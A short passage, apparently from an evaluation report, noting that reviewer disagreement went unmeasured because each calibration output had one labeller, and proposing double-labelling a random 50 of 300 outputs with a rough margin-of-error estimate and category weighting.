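| Share of divided items | Not measured |

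The company can't fill in two of the entries because only one person labelled each calibration output. Having two more reviewers label a random 50 of the 300 outputs would take 100 extra labels. If reviewers disagreed on 20% of those outputs, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, which is imprecise but enough to show whether disagreement is rare or common. As with the error rates, the company should weight the disagreement rate by each category's share of the 2,000 outputs.
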